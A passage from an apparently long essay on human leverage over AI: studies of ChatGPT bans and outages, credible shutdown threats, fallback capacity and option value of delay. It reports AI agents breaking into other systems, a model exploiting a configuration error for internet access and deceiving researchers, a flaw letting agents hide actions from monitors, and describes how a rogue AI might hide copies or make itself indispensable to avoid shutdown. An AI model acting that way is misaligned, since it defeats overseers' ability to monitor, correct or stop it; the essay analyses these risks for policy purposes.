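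The model is less reliable for a complete withdrawal. With an elasticity of 1 or below, it implies that output would fall to zero if all AI disappeared. That is wrong for generative AI today, because most people did their jobs without it until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could return to their old methods. If those methods could still produce 92 per cent of present output, the lasting loss would be at most 8 per cent, whatever the elasticity.

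This limit protects people only while the old methods remain available. If a company dismisses its translators, it can probably hire them back a year later. After twenty years, many will have retired and few young people will have trained to replace them. New companies might never have had a way to work without AI, and some products might be too complicated for people to make unaided. The loss of skill that Park and colleagues worry about would make withdrawing support more harmful, even if people could eventually relearn everything.

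### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy provided an early test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. The block came without warning and applied in one country, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian users with users in Austria and France.

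The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it refers to software releases, which are rare. On an average day, 2.4 per cent of the about 4,600 users who listed an employer or other organisation released anything, and the ban reduced this share by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and neither did the activity of users who listed no organisation. Releases recovered within days.

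The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, stopping before the Easter holiday. On an average day, about 23 per cent of users produced some output. The ban had no significant overall effect on this figure, and the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than about 4 per cent.

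On an average day, about 1.4 per cent of users closed an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported fault or task, and the ChatGPT ban lowered this by 0.45 percentage points. Experienced programmers accounted for most of the fall. Less experienced ones did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the ban's first two business days, and other programmers accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

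Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily correct, though they acknowledge that it might only have distracted them. Either way, withdrawing a tool can sometimes help the people who use it. But the chatbot dates from early 2023, and programmers now have far better ones, so the result is a weak guide to what a ban would do today.

The ban was also easy to avoid. Italians began searching for virtual private networks, which make an internet connection appear to come from another country. They could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programming, and rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a field experiment in which programmers with Copilot completed about 26 per cent more tasks. If losing all such tools reversed that gain, output would fall by about 21 per cent. The Italian study could not have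 detected such a fall, because Copilot remained available in Italy.

Investors seem to have expected more damage than the GitHub data show. *A cautionary tale* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) reports that researchers at the university's business school and the National University of Singapore studied the stock market values of Italian firms during the ban and concluded that the ban had hurt productivity. But share prices reflect guesses about the future. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that Italy would restrict other technology, so a fall in a firm's value doesn't necessarily mean that its staff got less done that month.

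### What happens during an outage

Outages offer a cleaner test than a ban because users do not choose when they happen. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) studies ChatGPT outages. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 per cent below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches.

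This is good evidence that many investors were using ChatGPT, but it does not show that the economy lost 6 per cent of anything valuable. An investor who delayed buying shares for an hour might have lost nothing. But Cheng and colleagues found that trading using generative AI made share prices more informative in the long run, so losing the technology permanently might matter more than losing it for an hour.

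A later study, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), looks at shorter intervals, using 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. It compares each stock's trading in every five-minute interval of an outage with its trading at the same time on the previous five trading days. This controls for differences between companies and for the usual pattern of trading over the day. The study can show how people behave when a chatbot is unavailable for a few minutes, but not how they would manage without it for a month.

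AI outages have become more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how Ookla, a company that measures internet services, analyzed problems reported by American users. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Four major AI apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. User growth may explain part of the increase, since more people could report each fault.

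When one chatbot fails, people often switch to another. The Built In commentary *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* observes that users moved easily between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini during one outage, and that many kept a second service afterwards. This makes an outage at one company much less costly than the loss of all AI. If a service that handled a quarter of all AI work failed and its rivals took on four-fifths of that work, total AI work would fall by only 5 per cent. With AI at 2 per cent of economic output, output would fall by about 0.1 per cent while the outage lasted.

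If support were withdrawn from all AI, nobody could switch to a rival supplier. Frequent outages may still be useful preparation if they lead companies to keep instructions, staff and older software that would let them work without any AI. They are poor preparation if companies learn only to buy from a second supplier, because both suppliers would stop at the same time.

### Four days without a chatbot

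In a South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop using all of them for four working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Ten people completed the study, six of them students.

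The participants managed without the chatbot but disliked doing so. Tasks took longer than they expected, and one participant worked overtime. Some accepted lower standards, such as a graduate student who stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to a professor. Others avoided asking colleagues for help because they worried about being a burden, though some of those who did ask found people more useful than the chatbot.

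Several participants waited for the four days to end. One dropped tasks she would normally have given to a chatbot, and said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week. Another, a junior developer, said he could not even catch a bug. But participants also understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the results were their own.

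Ten people who depended heavily on chatbots cannot represent a whole workforce, and the researchers did not measure output. But the postponed work suggests that any short test can understate the harm of a long withdrawal. Someone who puts off a task until Friday loses little if the chatbot comes back on Thursday. If it never comes back, that person has to learn the task, find someone else to do it or abandon it. Short tests can also overstate the harm, because they give people no time to adapt.

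If AI were withdrawn, some people might produce as much as they do now but have to work longer or harder. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked people how much time generative AI saved them and how their output had changed since they began using it. The correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008, so people who saved more time did not systematically produce more. About 36 per cent of users said their output had fallen. These answers rely on memory and guesswork, but they suggest that some people use the time they save for leisure or to do the same work with less effort.

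### Germany without Russian gas

People can overestimate the harm of losing something they depend on, as Germany found in 2022. Russia was supplying about half of Germany's gas when it invaded Ukraine that February. Germans argued about whether to stop buying Russian gas, and some industrial leaders warned that stopping would wreck the economy.

In *What if?* (2022), the economists Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues estimated that ending Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent. Some other estimates were several times as high. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

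The disagreement was largely about how easily gas could be replaced. Gas accounted for about 1 per cent of the economy, so by Hulten's theorem a 30 per cent shortage would reduce output by only about 0.3 per cent. If nothing could replace gas anywhere, output might fall by the full 30 per cent. Even very limited substitution, with an elasticity of 0.1, brings the loss down to 2.3 per cent in the constant-elasticity model, which would be a recession rather than a catastrophe.

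Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany during the summer of 2022 and stopped them at the start of September. German output still grew over the whole year, and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. Households and firms used about a fifth less gas than usual over the winter. Some factories switched to other fuels, while chemical companies imported ammonia and other products they had previously made from gas.

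This tests the forecast only imperfectly, because the forecast was about a sudden stop in the spring. Germany had the summer to fill its gas stores and find other suppliers, and the winter was mild. The government also spent heavily to protect households and firms from high prices, and production fell sharply in the industries that used the most gas. Bachmann and colleagues were right that the economy would adapt, but a sudden stop in a cold January could have cost more.

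Replacing AI in office work may be easier now than replacing gas in a furnace, because the people who used to do the work are mostly still there. But humanity could not use some of Germany's remedies. A country that gave up AI on its own could import products made with AI elsewhere, as German firms imported ammonia, but humanity as a whole would have nowhere to import them from. It also could not stockpile AI services in advance, although it would keep any software, designs and medicines that AI had already helped produce.

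### Use, investment and dependence

Surveys show that AI use is widespread, but not how much people rely on it. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers said they used AI at work. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already used AI. Almost a quarter of them made at least moderate use of agents, AI systems that can take actions on their own. The proportion among all companies is presumably lower.

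A worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email and a hospital that cannot admit patients without AI both count as users. To measure dependence, a survey would have to ask how long the organisation could carry on if the AI stopped, who would take over, and when those people last practised. Companies may not know the answers until they try working without the AI.

The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computer equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 per cent of output. The category includes a lot besides AI, and the figure doesn't adjust for the many chips that were imported. Even so, growth can depend heavily on building data centres.

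Depending on spending to build data centres is different from depending on what the data centres do. Spending on a new railway counts towards output straight away, but nobody relies on the line until trains start running. Similarly, a country could spend heavily on data centres that few people need, or come to rely completely on some that it built years ago. If investment in AI fell to zero, growth would slow and builders would lose work, but existing services could continue for as long as the hardware lasted.

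Humans could therefore use some of their leverage with less disruption than switching everything off would cause. Refusing to build new data centres or make more chips would slow the growth of AI systems while leaving current services running, and a developer could pause training and keep serving its customers. These measures would do little against a system that was already dangerous. They would be most useful early, when AI systems still needed more hardware to become self-sufficient.

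### Emergency options after a lapse

If humans acted too late, they might have to destroy equipment they also relied on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers how the United States could respond at short notice to a hostile AI that had spread around the world. He assumes the AI could function without human maintainers.

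The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer considers the effect on the AI highly uncertain, because buildings would shield many computers and nobody could find out how well without setting off a real pulse. He estimates that it would take roughly 150 detonations to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse.

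People would suffer massive harm from losing electricity, communications and computers. Vermeer warns that this could leave humans less able to fight the AI, especially if it had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. He thinks the option would make sense only against a threat to the survival of humanity or the American government, and only if it harmed the AI more than the AI's human opponents.

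He also examines shutting down the global internet, which might slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. A complete shutdown would be very difficult because the internet has so many alternative routes, and even a partial one would severely disrupt essential services. Specialised AI programs that hunted the hostile system might do less damage, but no reliable ones exist yet. They might also fail against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of them too.

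Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such an emergency and planning for one together. He excludes more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade an AI. Before a lapse, humans could let the hardware wear out instead of destroying it, if they could manage without it.

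## Whether humans would carry out a withdrawal that hurts them

Humans have leverage over AI only if the AI system or the company that runs it believes that humans would withdraw their support. The more the withdrawal would hurt humans, the harder this is to believe.

### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if carrying it out would be better for the threatener than backing down. Let H be the harm humans would suffer by backing down, q the probability that withdrawing support would prevent this harm, and C the cost of the withdrawal. If nothing else is at stake, humans should carry out the threat when

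q × H > C.

This has to be true when humans decide whether to carry out the threat. Making the threat is easy, because humans don't bear C if it works. If it fails, they have to bear C to carry it out and may gain little. Cutting the power to an AI system that is stealing money stops the theft, but cutting it a week later doesn't bring the money back. By then, the main reasons to act are to prevent another theft and to make the next threat more believable.

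Thomas Schelling studied threats that hurt both sides in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threatener can make such a threat believable by giving up the choice of whether to carry it out, for instance by building a device that does so automatically. A threatener can also threaten a risk instead of a certainty. If two climbers are roped together near a cliff, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge and make a fall more likely for both. A third option is to break a large threat into small ones and carry them out one at a time. The United States could not do this with its atomic bombs, which is partly why they were of little use during the Berlin blockade.

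### Too big to fail

Governments have long had this difficulty with banks. A government wants lenders to believe it will let a reckless bank fail, so they will be careful about where they put their money. But if a large bank is about to collapse and take others with it, rescuing it does less damage than letting it fail. In 1984, American regulators protected every depositor at Continental Illinois, including those with far more money than deposit insurance covered. In September 2008, the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. Markets panicked, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurance company AIG.

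The expectation of a rescue makes the problem worse. Lenders charge a bank less interest if they think the government will rescue it, which helps the bank grow and makes its failure even more damaging.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government announces that it will shut down any AI system that escapes its developer's control. If hospitals and payment networks come to rely on one of these systems, their operators may reasonably expect an exemption and so have less reason to prepare for a shutdown. Their lack of preparation makes the exemption more likely. A developer could protect its system from a shutdown just by selling a useful service cheaply, and an AI system with long-term aims of its own could protect itself the same way.

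Humans can lose their leverage over AI while it still needs them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system begins taking resources in a way that will harm humans by 10 units. A withdrawal would certainly stop it, and would harm the AI by 100 units because it can't run without power stations that people maintain. As humans hand over more work, a withdrawal harms them more, and that harm can come to exceed the 10 units it would prevent.

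| Year | Cost to humans of withdrawing | Cost to humans of backing down | Cost to the AI of a withdrawal | Better choice for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 | Withdraw |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 100 | Withdraw |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 100 | Back down |

In year 5, the AI depends on people as much as it did in year 1, so the dependence window is still open. But humans no longer have leverage over any demand that would harm them by less than 16.

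They might still do better to withdraw if they expected more demands. They would lose 20 to two demands of 10, but only 16 to a withdrawal that ended the matter for good. But when people consider each demand alone, it looks like a smaller loss than a withdrawal.

The people who decide may also weigh the harms and benefits differently from everyone else. A president who cut off a widely used AI system would get the blame for the disruption at once, while most of the benefit might come after the next election. A company that acted alone would lose customers to its rivals.

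### Withdrawing support in steps

Humans could withdraw only part of their support. Suppose that in year 5 of the example they threaten to withdraw 30 per cent of it, and that each side's losses shrink in proportion. Humans would lose 4.8 by carrying out the threat, less than the 10 they would lose by backing down. The AI would lose 30, so if it stood to gain 20 from its demand, it would do better to drop the demand.

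The possible steps differ greatly in whom they hurt. The table lists them roughly in order of immediate disruption to people who use AI.

| Step | Users | Developer | An AI system that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Wait for a better model | Loses sales | Loses little, since it can still run inside the company |
| Pause a training run | Notice nothing at first | Has idle chips and slower research | Loses little, and keeps aims that training might have changed |
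| Stop making chips or building data centres | Face shortages later | Grows more slowly | Has fewer copies in future, and none once the hardware wears out |
| Suspend one model | Switch to another | Loses customers | Stops, though the developer can restart it |
| Shut down many models | Have no good substitute | Loses most of its income | Stops, along with most of the systems that might help it |

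The order would change if the steps lasted different lengths of time. A ten-year halt to chipmaking would cost far more than a week without one model. The first two steps put pressure almost entirely on companies, so they are a poor way to influence an AI system unless its goals match the company's. Stopping chipmaking and construction would put more pressure on a dependent AI population.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a similar ladder for emergencies. He lists five things that a widespread AI system needs, roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Officials would begin by isolating a single system and would need approval from higher levels of government for larger shutdowns. He would set each step's threshold at about the harm the step itself would cause,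 which is close to the test for a credible threat.

Some of these steps may be missing in practice. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI problem too big for one data centre would probably involve many of them, so officials might have to jump from a local measure to a national one. Each step also has to last until the danger is gone, because an AI system could hide parts of itself on people's phones and computers, wait for news that the restrictions were ending, and then start again.

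### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and later resumed that work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

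OpenAI writes that the tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. But OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not apply to all research or training, or to products that customers were using.

The company paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

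OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so the company was giving up a valuable product.

These interruptions were short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October without internet access. Before that, OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that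 affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before its rival Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new model may well be safer, but the timing shows how expensive a longer delay would have been.

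Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February 2026, it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It seems to have dropped the pledge because keeping it would have hurt the company too much. But in August it reported that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI still promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, though it decides for itself which systems those are.

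The most severe step of the year affected a model already on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the model's safeguards, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to it and to a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

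A government was therefore willing to take an AI product away from its users, at least when they lost little. Few businesses could have come to rely on a model in three days, and Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* reports that Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, Anthropic objected that companies could hardly release advanced models if they had to withdraw one whenever somebody found a single way past its safeguards, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

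President Trump has since ruled out a general slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This makes it less believable that the American government would carry out a withdrawal that hurts the country, although the order in June shows that the same administration will act against a particular model. A president might also change his mind in an emergency.

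The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will accept delays and lost sales when one of their own systems alarms them. But almost every step the companies took came before a model's release, and all of the steps were short and left customers with other AI to use. They do not show whether people would give up AI that their hospitals or banks could not easily replace.

### The protest over GPT-4o

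People can resist losing an AI system even when they have a replacement. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some complained that the new model had disrupted how they worked, while others missed GPT-4o's warmth and described losing it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

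Withdrawing GPT-4o did little economic harm, since OpenAI was offering a newer model in its place. A government trying to shut down a popular system with no replacement could expect much more opposition. Some of it might come from people who believed they were protecting a companion, and estimates of lost output would not measure that opposition.

The protest is weaker evidence about how people would act in an emergency. OpenAI was not telling users that GPT-4o was about to do something terrible, and a company can give in to its customers more easily than a government can ignore a danger. Users' attachment also only delayed the model's removal, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

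### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how officials might approach a withdrawal in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise RAND held in 2025. Fifty people took part: 17 current or former government officials, and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security.

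Participants first learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

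Participants in every run wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to disconnect essential infrastructure before the agents reached it. They doubted the government could do either. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to switch off some without switching off all. Private companies owned many of the machines and some came from abroad, so the government would have needed help from many firms at short notice. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, in case the agents had already taken over the software.

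They were also unsure how much harm their own measures would do. They asked for estimates of the economic and social effects, and for backup systems for finance, food and health care. But they became more willing to take disruptive action when they thought further attacks might follow. In the credibility test's terms, they were comparing C with H without a good estimate of either.

Not knowing who was responsible made the choice harder. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted a forceful response. If an AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to stop the AI spreading, and they could hardly do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

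In every run, at least some participants wanted to keep developing AI to defend against further attacks. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A government that relied on AI for defence would be reluctant to shut down all AI, because it would lose its defences too.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack than of what they would do. Participants did not have to live with the consequences of the shutdowns they recommended, and the danger was unusually clear because people in the scenario had already died. An official asked to disconnect a profitable AI system because of a worrying laboratory test would find the decision much harder. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to reveal gaps in planning and do not claim that it predicts behaviour.

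### How fallback capacity restores credibility

Humans can make their threat to withdraw more credible by reducing how much withdrawal would hurt them. Fallback capacity is the people, skills and equipment that can keep essential services running without AI. In year 5 of the earlier example, humans would lose 16 by withdrawing and 10 by backing down. If fallback capacity halved the loss from withdrawing to 8, the threat would be credible again, although the AI would be no more dependent on humans than before.

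Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown when they need one if they expect people to have food, medicine and backup power. An AI system planning to escape human control then has more reason to expect a shutdown. For accidents, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. These need no decision at the time, so nobody can back out, but a false alarm could cut off a service that people need. He therefore thinks they are generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns.

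Fallback capacity can take several forms:

- **Retained skills.** The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Doctors and programmers could likewise do some of their work without AI to slow the decay of their skills.
- **Manual procedures.** A hospital can keep paper forms and a list of who does what if its software fails. These are cheap, but staff have to know how to use them.
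- **Alternative suppliers.** A second AI company is enough if only one model has to stop.
- **Rehearsed shutdowns.** Netflix used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers had to build services that could survive the loss. An organisation could turn off its AI for a day in the same way and see what went wrong.

Rehearsals matter because a written plan can fail when somebody has to use it. After the financial crisis, governments made large banks plan for their own orderly failure. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government had such a plan but judged it too risky to carry out, and instead arranged a takeover by another bank, with public guarantees. A government that had never practised running essential services without AI might likewise judge a withdrawal too risky.

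Preparation costs money even if nobody ever withdraws support. Suppose AI lowers a company's yearly costs from 100 to 70, and keeping people ready to take over would add 10. A competitor that kept nobody ready could charge less. If a withdrawal had a 2 per cent chance each year and would cost an unprepared company 300, the company's expected loss would be 6 a year, so spending 10 to avoid it would be a bad investment. But if the company's failure would also cost its customers 400, the total expected loss would be 14 a year, and society would gain from preparation that the company had good reason to skip. A company that expected the government to exempt it from a shutdown would have even less reason to prepare.

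Jackson thinks competition could sometimes encourage preparation. He compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint and the years of using it afterwards to a marathon. Firms or countries that lose the sprint might still do better in the long run if accidents harm them less. This is plausible for small, frequent failures, since a company that keeps running through an outage can win customers from one that doesn't. It is less convincing for a withdrawal of all AI, which no company has experienced and few would expect to face alone.

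Governments could require hospitals, banks and power companies to maintain fallback capacity, so that no firm would lose business by paying for it. Gruetzemacher thinks this would be politically easier than slowing AI down. But he observes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, so such requirements may still be politically difficult.

Governments would do best to start withdrawing while the old methods still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate work to AI can keep their power over it if they can still replace it.

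## Weighing an irreversible loss against the cost of restraint

Restraint is any step that slows AI down so that humans keep their leverage for longer, such as delaying a model, building fewer data centres or withdrawing support. People who choose it bear the losses immediately, but the danger it protects against may not exist. If they compare only the average gains and losses, they will often decide to go ahead without restraint. That comparison can mislead them when they cannot undo that decision and expect to know more later.

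### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If it waits, it can still flood the valley next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected gains leaves out, because the government can act on what it learns in the meantime. This holds even for a government that does not mind taking risks.

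Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. According to OECD guidance, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is worth 20 to humanity if it is safe, but has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case humans permanently lose 100 by going ahead. Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14 on average, while giving up AI altogether is worth 0, so an ordinary comparison favours going ahead.

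They could also hold back for a while to study the systems, which would lose them 2. If AI is dangerous, this has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the danger in time to avert the loss. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3, so waiting is worth 14 + 3 − 2 = 15, and they should wait.

| Chance that waiting reveals a danger | Loss if AI is dangerous | Expected benefit of waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
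|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 30% | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | Go ahead |
| 60% | 10, because people can repair the damage | 0.3 | 2 | Go ahead |

Waiting isn't worthwhile if people can repair the damage for 10, or if the damage is permanent but they have only a 30 per cent chance of finding out about it. With these numbers, waiting to avoid permanent damage is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40 per cent. Irreversibility is therefore a weak reason to wait unless people use the time to learn something.

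False alarms further weaken the case for waiting. If the research led people to reject a safe AI 6 per cent of the time, they would lose 0.95 × 0.06 × 20 = 1.14 on average, more than the net gain of 1 from waiting.

Economists measure option value in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is what learning is worth to people who wait, which is 3 in the example. The other measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, is the net gain from waiting, which is 1. Quoting the 3 without subtracting the cost of waiting would overstate the case for restraint.

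The basic result applies to all-or-nothing choices like this one, but is less reliable when people can choose how much AI to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research organisation Resources for the Future, argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised. It identifies an exception, which arises when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

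### Permanent costs of restraint

Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But a policy also has sunk costs, which nobody can recover if it turns out to be unnecessary, and these favour waiting. The OECD likewise notes that a policy's benefits may be irreversible, and so may its costs, for instance when it requires equipment that has only one use.

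Restraint on AI could cause irreversible losses of both money and lives. A company that abandons a half-built chip factory loses most of what it spent, and a patient who dies before a delayed cure arrives does not benefit when the delay ends.

Suppose that halting AI would cost 4, which nobody could recover, and would remove a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. Halting it now saves 5 on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose people will find out within a year whether AI is dangerous, even if they do not halt it. If a dangerous AI has a 10 per cent chance of doing its damage during that year, the average cost of putting off the decision is

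0.05 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4) = 0.68.

This is much less than 4, so they should put off halting AI. If the chance is 90 per cent, the average cost rises to 4.52 and they should halt it now. The choice depends on whether clear evidence will arrive before the damage does. Cotra doubts that anyone could easily tell when AI had stopped needing humans, which is a reason to fear that the evidence will not arrive in time.

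### Bostrom's estimate of what delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counts the lives that would be lost to delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He thinks launching it would be more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people would live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now then gives people longer lives, on average, than never launching if

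(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people's remaining life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

People could also launch later, after safety research had reduced the risk. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

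(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If this is negative, they should launch at once. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives the best wait in other cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
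| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die while waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough to get most of the benefit.

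Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but some of his results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, people in the basic model should launch now. If they value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again. And if they value extra years less the more they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years.

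Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. In his illustrations, the risk of extinction falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, which removes about 30 per cent of it. At 5 per cent a year, the same improvement would take seven years. A short pause at that point could therefore be worth more than a long one now. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly research reduces the risk.

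Bostrom brings option value into the model by adding safety tests. The best plan is then to launch soon after good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the risk rises slightly.

Bostrom does not think these results alone justify any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, enforcement might require an oppressive government, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

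### What Bostrom's estimate leaves out

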